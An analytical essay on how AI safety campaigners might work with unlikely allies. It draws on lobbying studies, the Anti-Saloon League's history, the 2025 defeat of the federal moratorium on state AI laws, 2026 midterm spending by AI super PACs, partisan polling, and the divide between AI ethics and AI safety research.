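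The sociologist Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same groups and found that neither their organisation nor their tactics affected their success. He thought national crises largely explained when groups won. The sample was small, contained many trade unions and included groups whose fates may have depended on one another. A losing group may also split because its members blame each other, so factions could be a result of failure as well as a cause.

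Giugni's *Useless Protest?*, a later study of American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements, found that they had little if any effect on policy on their own. Any effect depended on protest coinciding with favourable public opinion and political allies. This suggests that allies are valuable, but that a coalition without public support is unlikely to affect policy much.

### Bills in Congress and California

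Studies of lobbying have much larger samples and can measure more directly how much coalition partners differ. The political scientist Geoffrey Lorenz examined more than 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. Most bills die because a committee never considers them, so committee leaders have to guess which ones could attract enough support to be worth the time. Lorenz found that committees favoured bills whose supporters represented many different industries and causes. They did not similarly favour bills backed by large but uniform coalitions or by groups that donated heavily to campaigns.

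The relationship was stronger for the majority party's bills and in periods of divided government, when different parties control different parts of government. LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* connects this to polarisation, which changes the kind of support a viable bill needs. Lorenz's records of who supported each bill came from a nonprofit that covered only about a fifth of bills and concentrated on prominent ones, so the pattern may not hold for obscure legislation. Committee consideration is also only the first step towards a bill becoming law.

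California's records make it possible to follow bills further, because committee staff list the organisations that write in for or against each one. Their analyses cover 33,176 bills from 1997 to 2018. One can score the diversity of a bill's supporters as

*D* = 1 − Σ*s*ᵢ²

where *s*ᵢ is the share of supporters that belong to each type, such as business, labour or government. A coalition made up only of businesses scores 0, and one divided equally among five types scores 0.8.

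A one-point increase in *D*, the full range of the scale, was associated with about 20 to 25 percent higher odds of passing both chambers. For a bill with an even chance, that is a rise from 50 to about 55 percent. Each supporter above the average was associated with 1 to 3 percent higher odds, so roughly 6 to 22 extra supporters would match the largest possible gain from diversity. These effects are modest, and in a more detailed breakdown, the estimated gain from diversity was close to zero at every coalition size when the supporters included no organisation representing a racial minority.

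Coalitions that were both very large and very diverse also gained less than one would expect from the separate effects of size and diversity, and the shortfall was greater when racial minority organisations took part. This additional shortfall largely disappeared among the quarter of coalitions whose members had most often taken the same side before. In these coalitions, diversity seemed to matter more than size.

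Two police reform bills from the 2019–2020 session illustrate how experience of taking the same side may help coalitions. AB 392 passed with more than 200 supporting organisations of eight types, while SB 731 failed with 66 organisations of six types. Asian Americans Advancing Justice, a civil rights organisation, supported both. It had previously sided 27 times with a union that backed AB 392, but only 13 times with a union that backed SB 731. The bills differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only an illustration.

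### Welfare reform and federal regulations

Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) studies a single case, the welfare reform that Congress passed in 1996. Advocates for poor Americans had little money, so in the years before the reform they worked with very different partners to pool resources and get information to legislators. Phinney argues that this gave them influence. But the reform ended the federal guarantee of cash aid to poor families, which many of these advocates wanted to keep, so any influence they had was limited to the law's details.

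Agencies usually have to publish a draft regulation and invite comments before issuing a final rule, so researchers can compare what groups asked for with what changed. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied comments that several organisations had signed together on nearly 350 federal rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions that combined different types of organisation, but not those of coalitions that were bipartisan or dominated by business. Agency officials don't stand for election, which may be why they cared less about a coalition's party mix than legislators might.

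Nelson and Yackee (2012) found that coalitions influenced federal rules when their members agreed on a position and could supply technical information. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied a later stage, when the president's budget office reviews draft regulations. They expected lobbying to work best when different groups agreed, and found across more than 1,500 regulations that lobbying was associated with changes during the review.

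Dwidar later studied about 1,700 coalitions that campaigned for social, racial and economic justice. In an introduction to the resulting book, Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Power to the Partners*, Dwidar writes that coalitions succeed systematically only when their members have different backgrounds and specialties and their structure helps them learn together and adapt.

### When breadth costs more than it brings

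*When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) gives the clearest evidence that breadth can hurt a coalition. It studied 122 coalitions lobbying on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. More diverse coalitions were significantly more likely to get the policies they wanted on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but less likely to on issues that attracted little.

Junk calls this condition "advocacy salience", meaning attention from lobbyists, which may differ from public attention. When many groups are fighting over an issue, policymakers worry more about the consequences of a decision that lacks broad support. The pressure also gives coalition partners a reason to settle their differences. On a quiet issue, policymakers need less reassurance, but working together still takes effort and compromise.

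Working in a coalition can have considerable drawbacks. Partners have to consult their own members before agreeing to anything, which slows decisions, and each may want credit for the result. One partner's bad reputation can also harm the others. Most coalitions seem to stay small. For *Interest Group Coalitions in the States*, Newmark and Nownes (2025) surveyed more than 2,000 lobbyists across all 50 American states and found that coalitions tended to have ten members or fewer.

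A broader coalition can also end up asking for less. Suppose each partner independently objects to one in five clauses of a draft bill, and the coalition drops every clause that anyone objects to. Three partners would keep about half of the draft, and ten would keep about a tenth. Real partners bargain, so they would usually keep more, but they may do so by making the wording vague.

Broad coalitions could win more often partly because they ask for less, which is a problem for nearly all the studies. Counting bills passed treats a weakened bill as a full victory. A study that measures whether a coalition got its stated position has a similar weakness if the partners lowered their demands before stating it.

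### Breadth may follow success

Broad coalitions may also form around bills that would have passed anyway, since groups like to be associated with victories and popular bills are easy to endorse. Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may contribute more to a bipartisan coalition if they see its bipartisanship as a sign that it will probably win.

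Bills backed by broad coalitions can pass more often even if the coalitions have no effect. In an invented set of 200 bills, half are popular and have an 80 percent chance of passing, while the rest have a 20 percent chance. Broad coalitions form around 60 of the popular bills and 20 of the unpopular ones. On average, 65 percent of the bills with broad coalitions would pass, compared with 40 percent of the others, because the coalitions formed mostly around popular bills.

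| | Broad coalition | Narrow coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Popular bills | 48 of 60 pass | 32 of 40 pass |
| Unpopular bills | 4 of 20 pass | 16 of 80 pass |
| All bills | 52 of 80 pass (65%) | 48 of 120 pass (40%) |

Broad coalitions appear to raise a bill's chance of passing by 25 percentage points, even though they have no effect on it. The difference disappears if researchers compare equally popular bills, but researchers rarely know how popular a bill was before anyone lobbied for it.

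Broad coalitions can also look less effective than they are, if campaigners bring in unusual partners mainly when a bill is controversial or in trouble. This could help explain why some early studies, including one by Mahoney and Baumgartner in 2004, found that lobbying in coalitions made no difference or was associated with failure.

None of the main studies fully solves the problem. The California estimates control for a bill's topic, its year and its author's position in the legislature, but not for how likely it was to pass from the start. Phinney can trace who worked with whom before the welfare reform, but not what the law would have looked like without those collaborations. In Dwidar's data, the comments came before the final rules, but groups could still have gathered behind changes they expected the agency to accept. Haeder and Yackee used a selection model, which first estimates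 how cases come to be in a comparison and then adjusts for this when estimating the outcome, so errors in the first estimate carry over into the second.

The patterns that Lorenz and Junk found are better evidence that breadth itself matters. The relationship Lorenz found was strongest where committee leaders had most to gain from knowing whether a bill could attract wide support, as the signalling theory predicts. Junk's pattern is hard to explain by groups joining likely winners, because groups would have to join them on busy issues and avoid them on quiet ones. Neither pattern rules out other explanations, but together they make it likely that policymakers sometimes respond to breadth, and not just to whatever drew the partners to the coalition.

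### What this predicts for AI policy

If these findings carry over to AI, a campaign should gain more from adding one partner of a new kind, such as a union or a trade association, than from adding several more AI safety groups. In Congress, this advantage should appear early, when committees choose which bills to consider. It should be greatest on bills that many lobbyists are fighting over. On matters that few lobbyists follow, such as the details of a testing standard, a small group of specialists should do better than a broad alliance.

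Partners who have worked together before will probably achieve more than partners who meet over a single bill, so the movement's newest alliances may disappoint at first. Broad coalitions will probably find it easier to block a bill than to write one, since they only have to share an objection. When they do win a law, it will probably require less than the AI safety groups wanted, and provisions on loss of control could be weakened or dropped if the other partners care little about them.

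The order of events is the best available check on whether a coalition's breadth caused a win. Dissimilar partners probably helped if they joined while a bill's prospects were poor and undecided legislators then came to support it, but probably not if they joined once the votes were secure. Final vote totals are much weaker evidence, even when as lopsided as the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the federal moratorium, because legislators also like to be on the winning side.

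## Working with both political parties

When a party adopts an issue, its leaders can bring campaigners' bills to a vote, its staff can draft them, and its members feel pressure to vote together. But the other party's legislators then have a reason to oppose those bills, since passing them would give their rivals a victory. Political scientists say a party "owns" an issue when voters trust it more than its opponents to handle that issue.

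In the US Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes. Suppose the majority party has 54 seats. A bill backed by all its members and nobody else fails. A bill backed by two-thirds of each party gets about 67 votes, but it may never reach a vote because no party leader has made it a priority.

### How the Anti-Saloon League won votes in both parties

American opponents of alcohol tried two ways of dealing with parties. One was the Prohibition Party, founded in 1869, which asked its supporters to abandon the Republicans and Democrats and vote for its candidates. It never won much more than 2 percent of the presidential vote, and it sometimes hurt its nearest allies. In 1884 its candidate took about 25,000 votes in New York. The Republicans, who were generally friendlier to its cause than the Democrats, lost the state by little more than 1,000 votes, and with it the presidency.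 The party's members also disagreed about what else a prohibitionist had to believe, and in 1896 they split over whether to campaign only on alcohol or also for reforms such as votes for women.

The Anti-Saloon League, founded in Ohio in 1893, ran no candidates. It asked politicians how they would vote on alcohol and told its supporters, whom it reached mainly through Protestant churches, to back whoever voted "dry". That could mean a Republican in one district and a Democrat in the next. Politicians' own drinking did not matter to the League. Warren Harding, the future president, drank whiskey but voted for national prohibition as a senator.

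This approach also made better use of each vote. If a candidate leads 51 percent to 49 and 2 percent of voters leave for a third party, the race is tied, but if they switch to the opponent, the candidate loses by two points. Myron Herrick, a Republican, won the governorship of Ohio in 1903 by more than 100,000 votes, then weakened a bill that would have let neighbourhoods vote to close their saloons. The League backed his Democratic opponent in 1905, and Herrick lost while other Republicans on the state ticket won.

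In December 1917, the House of Representatives approved the Eighteenth Amendment, which banned the alcohol trade, by 282 votes to 128. Democrats supported it by 141 to 64 and Republicans by 137 to 62, or 69 percent of the votes cast in each party. The Anti-Saloon League was only partly responsible, since the war had turned many Americans against brewers of German descent, a new income tax had made the government less dependent on taxing drink, and many states had already gone dry.

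The League had also won votes from people who cared little about its cause, and Congress never paid for serious enforcement of Prohibition. By the early 1930s the League had lost much of its independence from party politics. Some of its leaders had campaigned in 1928 against Al Smith, the Democratic candidate for president, who opposed Prohibition. The Democrats won in 1932 on a platform of repeal, and the country repealed Prohibition the next year.

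AI campaigners would find this strategy harder to copy. The League could judge politicians by one question for decades because "dry" always meant the same thing. Leicht argues that useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology, and that a movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level or a fixed limit on computing power would now have an unworkable demand. He compares such a movement to the Brexit campaign, which united very different people behind one policy but could not transfer their support to anything else.

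### Who defeated the federal moratorium

The proposed moratorium would have blocked state AI laws for ten years. According to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, it entered President Trump's 2025 budget bill so quietly that opposition grew only after the House had passed the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a right-wing congresswoman from Georgia, voted for the bill and later said she had not known the moratorium was in it.

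Republicans controlled the Senate and could pass a budget bill without any Democratic votes. But Senate rules keep provisions unrelated to the budget out of such bills, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort, tied the moratorium to federal grants for AI and broadband. Axios (2025) reported that this backfired. Campaigners warned that states that regulated AI could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme, not just of the $500 million meant for AI.

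Opposition to the moratorium was unusually broad. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and organisations from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. More than 140 civil society groups had also objected, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Senate Democrats would probably all vote against the moratorium, so its opponents needed only four Republican votes.

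Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was the most prominent of them, and she nearly changed sides. She agreed with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and, as Inside Privacy explains, to exempt certain state laws. Campaigners said the deal would still endanger Tennessee's protections for children and artists. Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and others angrily contacted her office. Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, in proposing to delete the moratorium.

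Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists told The Verge that the result was entirely due to Bannon and the activist Mike Davis, who had urged Bannon's audience to call their senators. Davis claimed that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts. "Entirely" is too strong, because four Republicans could not have blocked the moratorium without the Democrats, and Davis has an interest in playing up the campaign. But the order of events suggests that conservatives were decisive. The moratorium had seemed likely to pass until Republican governors, lawmakers and think tanks wore down its support, according to the Associated Press's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Conservatives joined the opposition while the outcome was in doubt, and the votes it still needed were Republican.

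Far fewer senators opposed the moratorium than the final vote of 99 to 1 suggests. Mark Beall, who lobbies for the AI Policy Network, told Woolf that at about one in the morning "everyone sort of realised that the votes weren't there." Cruz then voted to delete his own provision. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it.

The winners agreed that Washington should not stop states from regulating AI, but on little else. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wanted to protect children while keeping regulation light. Cantwell wanted a federal framework that would speed up American leadership in AI. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation wanted to beat China. Greene worried that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, but hardly anyone else in these accounts mentioned a loss of control. Leicht thinks PauseAI contributed very little to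 the campaign compared with Bannon. The AI safety movement therefore probably gained more from this victory than it contributed.

### From a shared objection to shared principles

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) then tried to get similar partners to agree on what they wanted. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates (Hardin, 2026, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*). The proposed ban was much closer to the AI safety movement's main concern than anything in the moratorium debate. But the statement was only a sentence long, and left open how a law would define superintelligence,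 who would enforce the ban and what to do if China ignored it.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 was much broader, with 33 principles on subjects such as human control, concentrated power and family life. It was drafted over several workshops and ratified at a meeting in New Orleans. The principles include labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot, no legal personhood for AI systems, and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain serious harms. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the country's largest union federation, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies both signed it. It also lists PauseAI and ControlAI as supporters. However, endorsing a principle does not commit anyone to supporting a bill, and most of the endorsers FLI named were campaigners, media figures or former officials, who do not vote on legislation.

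In May 2026 a narrower group, made up of Bannon, Amy Kremer of Humans First and more than 60 other Trump supporters, asked Trump directly to have powerful AI models tested and approved before release. Axios reported that most of the White House favoured light regulation, and that even officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval. Later that week Trump decided not to sign an executive order on AI that many in Washington had thought was certain. Fortune (2026) attributed the decision to lobbying by technology billionaires. The populist right could help to stop a bill in the Senate but could not get Trump to act against the industry.

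The alliance was most visible on 15 September 2026, when FLI held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. Bernie Sanders and Bannon spoke, according to AFP's *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment* (2026). The announced speakers also included Blackburn, the Texas Democrat Greg Casar, evangelical and Catholic leaders, and Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic.

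Randi Weingarten and Megan Garcia agreed that people should stay in control of AI, but they wanted politicians to do different things. Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, told Axios that an agreement with Microsoft to protect students' data was the kind of solution she had in mind. Garcia, who lost her son to suicide, wanted Congress to protect children from social media and chatbots, and warned that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good law on children's online safety. A bill could satisfy both women without addressing superintelligence.

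### The bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar also introduced in September 2026, went much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with any listed "precursor" trait, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason in November, objected that the bill would cover existing technology.

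Congress has not passed the bill. It is closer to what MIRI and ControlAI want than anything the left and right have agreed on, but it is also more partisan, because Casar is a Democrat and Sanders is an independent who sits with the Democrats. A Republican willing to share a stage with Sanders might not vote to create a new federal department that he designed. In November Casar said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) would be a priority in the next Congress. A Republican could find that easier to support, because it names one dangerous activity and might not require a new department.

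Other proposals fared no better. Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). That month, CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) that some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until Congress passed safeguards.

### Election money and the midterms

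Most of the election spending on AI went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The super PAC Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Each has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats, so both support allies in either party, as the Anti-Saloon League did.

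*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Public First also received $1 million from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic itself gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of it was spent on elections. The condition is a real limit, but with Anthropic's money paying for its other work, the nonprofit may find it easier to raise election money elsewhere. Opponents can also describe the contest as one between two groups of AI companies, which makes Public First a poor example of independent public concern.

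The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on advanced AI. Bores ran in a Democratic congressional primary in June 2026. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million.

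Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future spent millions without getting a friendlier candidate. The result is therefore weak evidence that the industry can punish politicians who regulate it. Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival and lost too. Neither network showed that it could decide a race on this issue.

The November results are even harder to interpret. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) records the outcome of each contest. The table adds the New York primary.

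| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future against Bores, $8.1 million; Public First for Bores, about $15 million (Stan) | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future for Darline Graham, a Republican, $4.8 million (Stan) | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First against Gabe Evans, a Republican, $600,000 (White) | Evans lost |
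| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, in the primary, $509,000; the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance against her in the general election, $612,000 (White) | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First for Rhett Marques, a Republican, in the primary, $960,000 (White) | Marques lost the general election |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts, a Republican, in the primary, $263,000 (White) | Ricketts won |

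In five of these six contests, one of the AI groups had backed or opposed the Republican in the general election. Four of those Republicans lost, whether the group had backed or opposed them. The simplest explanation is that it was a terrible night for Republicans. Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*). White also found that cryptocurrency and AI groups together had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races, but more than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in Ohio.

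Leading the Future barely tested its power in competitive races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, and campaign finance observers thought the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. Stan reports that Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

There is better evidence that data centres affected the elections. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Graham's opponent in South Carolina, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger about data centres helped Democrats win. If Democratic leaders believe this, they have a strong reason to claim the wider issue of AI for their party. That might help the AI safety movement get hearings and bills, but voters who dislike a nearby data centre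 do not necessarily want limits on superintelligence.

### Whether AI risk is becoming partisan

Polls find that Democrats and Republicans worry about AI to a similar degree but increasingly differ on what to do about it. In June 2025, Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found the two parties almost equally concerned. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes an early 2026 Annenberg survey in which two-thirds of Americans said the government had done too little to restrain AI, with hardly any difference between the parties.

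*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) found that by September 2026, 76 percent of Democrats said AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. The survey asked a different question from Pew's, so it does not prove that opinion has changed. Democrats and Republicans still gave similar importance to keeping AI under human control.

Proposals that involve other countries seem to divide Democrats and Republicans more. Fox News (2026) found that about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. By contrast, the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reported that both parties supported a government review of the most advanced models before release, in a poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation.

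| Question | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center, June 2025) | 50% | 51% |
| AI is developing too quickly (Labow, September 2026) | 54% | 76% |
| Support a formal review of advanced models before release (Star-Telegram) | 64% | 76% |
| Coordinate AI rules with other countries (Fox News, May 2026) | about 40% | about 60% |

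These differences matter more to some AI safety groups than others. An institute that wants AI tested before release has majority support in both parties. Many Republicans would probably oppose MIRI's proposed treaty even if they were frightened of AI. In a Politico poll, 63 percent of Americans said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were divided on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump's voters were particularly likely to want to keep the lead.

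Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Republicans had become more positive and Democrats much more negative, according to an Axios Harris poll described by The Washington Times (2026). Some Republicans may therefore hear a campaign against AI companies as a Democratic message, though Bannon's hostility to those companies shows that this is not inevitable.

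Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trusted Democrats more, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports from the same survey that only about half the supporters of each party thought their own party was better on AI. The movement still has an opportunity to work with both parties, but probably a smaller one on a treaty than on domestic safety rules.

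### Objections to unlikely partners

Many people on the left think Bannon's politics do serious harm and that appearing with him makes those politics more respectable. Conservatives can say the same about Sanders. An AI safety group could reply that agreeing with someone on one vote does not mean endorsing their other views, and that a threat to everyone's survival justifies uncomfortable alliances.

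The Anti-Saloon League acted on that reply, and in parts of the country in the 1920s its supporters worked with the Ku Klux Klan to enforce Prohibition. A group that judges partners only by their position on its own issue has no reason to turn away anyone who agrees with it on that issue. AI safety groups can avoid some of this problem by campaigning separately from people they object to. In the moratorium fight, Republican governors and civil society groups organised separate letters and Bannon's listeners called their senators, so all three put pressure on the Senate without having to share a platform.

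Partners who join a coalition for different reasons may also leave it for those reasons. Blackburn accepted a five-year moratorium when she thought it would protect children and artists, even though it would still have blocked many state laws on catastrophic risk. The League dealt with unreliable politicians by making it politically risky for them to change their minds. Bannon and Davis did something similar by encouraging thousands of people to contact the Senate. The AI safety movement was less able to do this alone, so it depended on partners who could also have accepted a compromise that ignored its concerns.

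A politician's unpopularity can also spread to a cause. In Kansas, the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future ran an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". The candidate it supported lost, but the advertisement cost little and Republicans did badly across the country, so the loss is weak evidence that such attacks fail. Bannon's support makes AI regulation harder to dismiss as a left-wing project, but may put off some Democrats. No published experiment seems to have measured which effect is larger.

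FLI organised the superintelligence statement, the declaration and the assembly, so a sceptical senator may doubt that its partners reached their positions independently. Bannon had opposed the moratorium before any of the three, which is good evidence that at least one partner did.

### Blocking laws and passing them

So far, cross-party alliances have stopped federal AI legislation more easily than they have passed it. The defeat of the moratorium was a clear and lasting success. Republican lawmakers tried again that autumn (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). A year later the moratorium was still not law, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) described a privacy group that had contested every federal attempt to override state laws since December 2025.

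This is what the lobbying research would predict. Paxton and Cantwell could both support deleting the moratorium without agreeing on any rule that states should adopt. A bill also has to pass several stages, and its opponents can stop it at any of them.

However, the evidence is limited. The case for blocking rests mainly on one vote, and most bills in Congress die whether or not they have support from both parties. No purely Democratic campaign for AI safety has produced a federal law either, so the lack of one does not show that working with Republicans prevented it.

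There is also at least one counterexample. In 2025, with wide support from both parties and an endorsement from Melania Trump, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which aims to stop the spread of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. The harm was easy to understand, the demand was specific, and hardly anyone wanted to defend the perpetrators. Preventing a loss of control over AI has none of these advantages yet, because the worst harm has not happened and the proposed remedies would restrict some of the world's richest companies.

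Support from both parties can also help a bill that AI safety campaigners dislike. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed federal AI rules that would override state laws for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Democrats had offered a compromise like this in 2025, Cruz might not have needed Blackburn's support.

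The movement has had more success passing laws in states that one party controls. New York, where Democrats hold the legislature and the governorship, enacted the RAISE Act, and California also passed AI laws. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing rules like these, so conservatives in the Senate mattered. Even when the movement relies mainly on one party to pass state laws, it can still need the other party in Congress to protect them.

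Democrats will have more power over federal legislation after the midterms, but they will still need Republicans. They held 47 Senate seats before the election, counting allied independents. Seven gains would give them 54, and the two races still undecided the morning after the vote could raise that to 56, four short of the 60 needed to end debate. Trump can also veto bills until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in a full House, 32 more than NBC's projection for the Democrats. They will be able to hold hearings and choose which AI bills come to the floor, but any law will need either Trump's approval or many Republicans willing to defy him.

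## Joining with campaigns on jobs, children and AI ethics

Many Americans think AI could end humanity, but few rank it among their most important issues when they vote. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026. In it, 27 percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction. Most of this group, equal to 25 percent of the whole sample, did not include AI in their two most important issues. Only about 7 percent of those who expected extinction did include it, barely more than the 6 percent of all voters who did.

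Campaigns about jobs, children and data centres could supply the voters that AI safety groups lack. The danger is that these partners' demands will crowd out the aim of preventing a catastrophe. Let *p* be the chance that a bill passes, and *q* the chance that a provision on loss of control survives the drafting. A law without the provision can do harm, because legislators may feel they have dealt with AI and move on. Let *d* be that harm, as a fraction of what the provision is worth. Then:

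expected gain = *pq* − *dp*(1 − *q*)

Suppose AI safety groups campaigning alone have a 5 percent chance of passing a bill and would keep the safety provision 90 percent of the time, while partners would raise the chance of passing to 40 percent. If a weak law without the provision does no harm, joining the partners is the better choice as long as the provision survives more than about 11 percent of the time. That threshold rises to about 26 percent if a weak law does a fifth as much harm as a law with the provision does good, and to about 40 percent if it does half as much. The numbers are made up, but they illustrate why reasonable people disagree. Weak laws can be acceptable to someone who expects Congress to return to AI every year, but not to someone who expects only one serious law before AI becomes dangerous.

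### How a shared slogan becomes one partner's law

Coalition partners can lose a provision without being betrayed, because they may never have wanted the same thing. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, introduced the term "conflationary alliance" in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term*, after asking people what they meant by "consciousness". He concluded that people use the word for whatever inner experience they value, so they can all agree that consciousness matters without agreeing on what it is. *Conflationary Alliances*, a page on a forum for AI safety research, suggests that the same may be true of "safety" and "alignment". Asking what the word means helps members of such an alliance think more clearly, but it could also weaken their sense of being on the same side.

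"Existential risk" is also coming to mean different things to different campaigners. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, describes the concentration of power and wealth in technology companies as "the greatest existential risk facing society today". It recommends taxing AI computation and developing AI under public control. A PauseAI supporter could oppose the same data centre as a reader of this essay, but might be just as frightened of a superintelligence built by a government.

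The table follows an imaginary alliance of an AI safety institute, a union and a parents' group from a slogan to a law.

| Stage | AI safety institute | Union | Parents' group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan: "Keep humans in control" | Nobody builds an AI that people cannot shut down | A manager, not software, decides whom to fire | Parents decide what a chatbot can say to their child |
| Demand: "Test AI before release" | Tests for deception and resistance to shutdown | Tests for unfair monitoring and dismissal | Tests for sexual content and encouragement of self-harm |
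| Law | Nothing on loss of control | A government study of AI at work | Compulsory tests of chatbots that children use |

The slogan requires no concessions from the partners. The demand is more specific, but each partner can still read it as calling for the tests it wants. Somebody loses only when lawyers have to define "test" and "harm". Legislators are then likely to prefer the harm that already has victims, and companies have a reason to accept a narrow law if it prevents a broad one. The parents celebrate the law, with good reason, while the institute can either oppose a law its allies fought for or praise one that does nothing about its main concern.

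### The divide between AI ethics and AI safety

Of its potential allies, the movement has quarrelled longest with AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of workers who prepare training data. Some of these researchers were criticising AI companies long before most politicians had heard of either field.

The two groups of researchers seldom write papers together. For their 2026 conference paper, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then had a language model remove papers that belonged to neither field, which left 6,442. They scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list. A paper with only safety keywords counted as pure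 safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. They scored authors the same way and linked any two who had written together, leaving out people with only one paper.

In this co-authorship network of 4,564 people, 83.1 percent of links joined two people in the same camp. The camps are of similar size, so the figure would have been about half if people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp. Safety researchers kept 73.5 percent of their links within their own camp and ethics researchers 68.2 percent.

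The separation is real, but the headline figure probably exaggerates it. Roytburg and Miller classify 51 percent of the authors in the network as mixed, but their three percentages are exactly consistent with every link joining two safety authors, two ethics authors, or one of each. This suggests that they either left mixed authors out of the calculation or assigned them to a side, and mixed authors are the people most likely to connect the camps. Roytburg and Miller emphasise that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the camps, but the figure was still 52.9 percent when they shuffled the labels at random. Most of this dependence on a few people therefore has little to do with the division between ethics and safety. Co-authorship also doesn't show whether people read each other's work or would sign the same letter.

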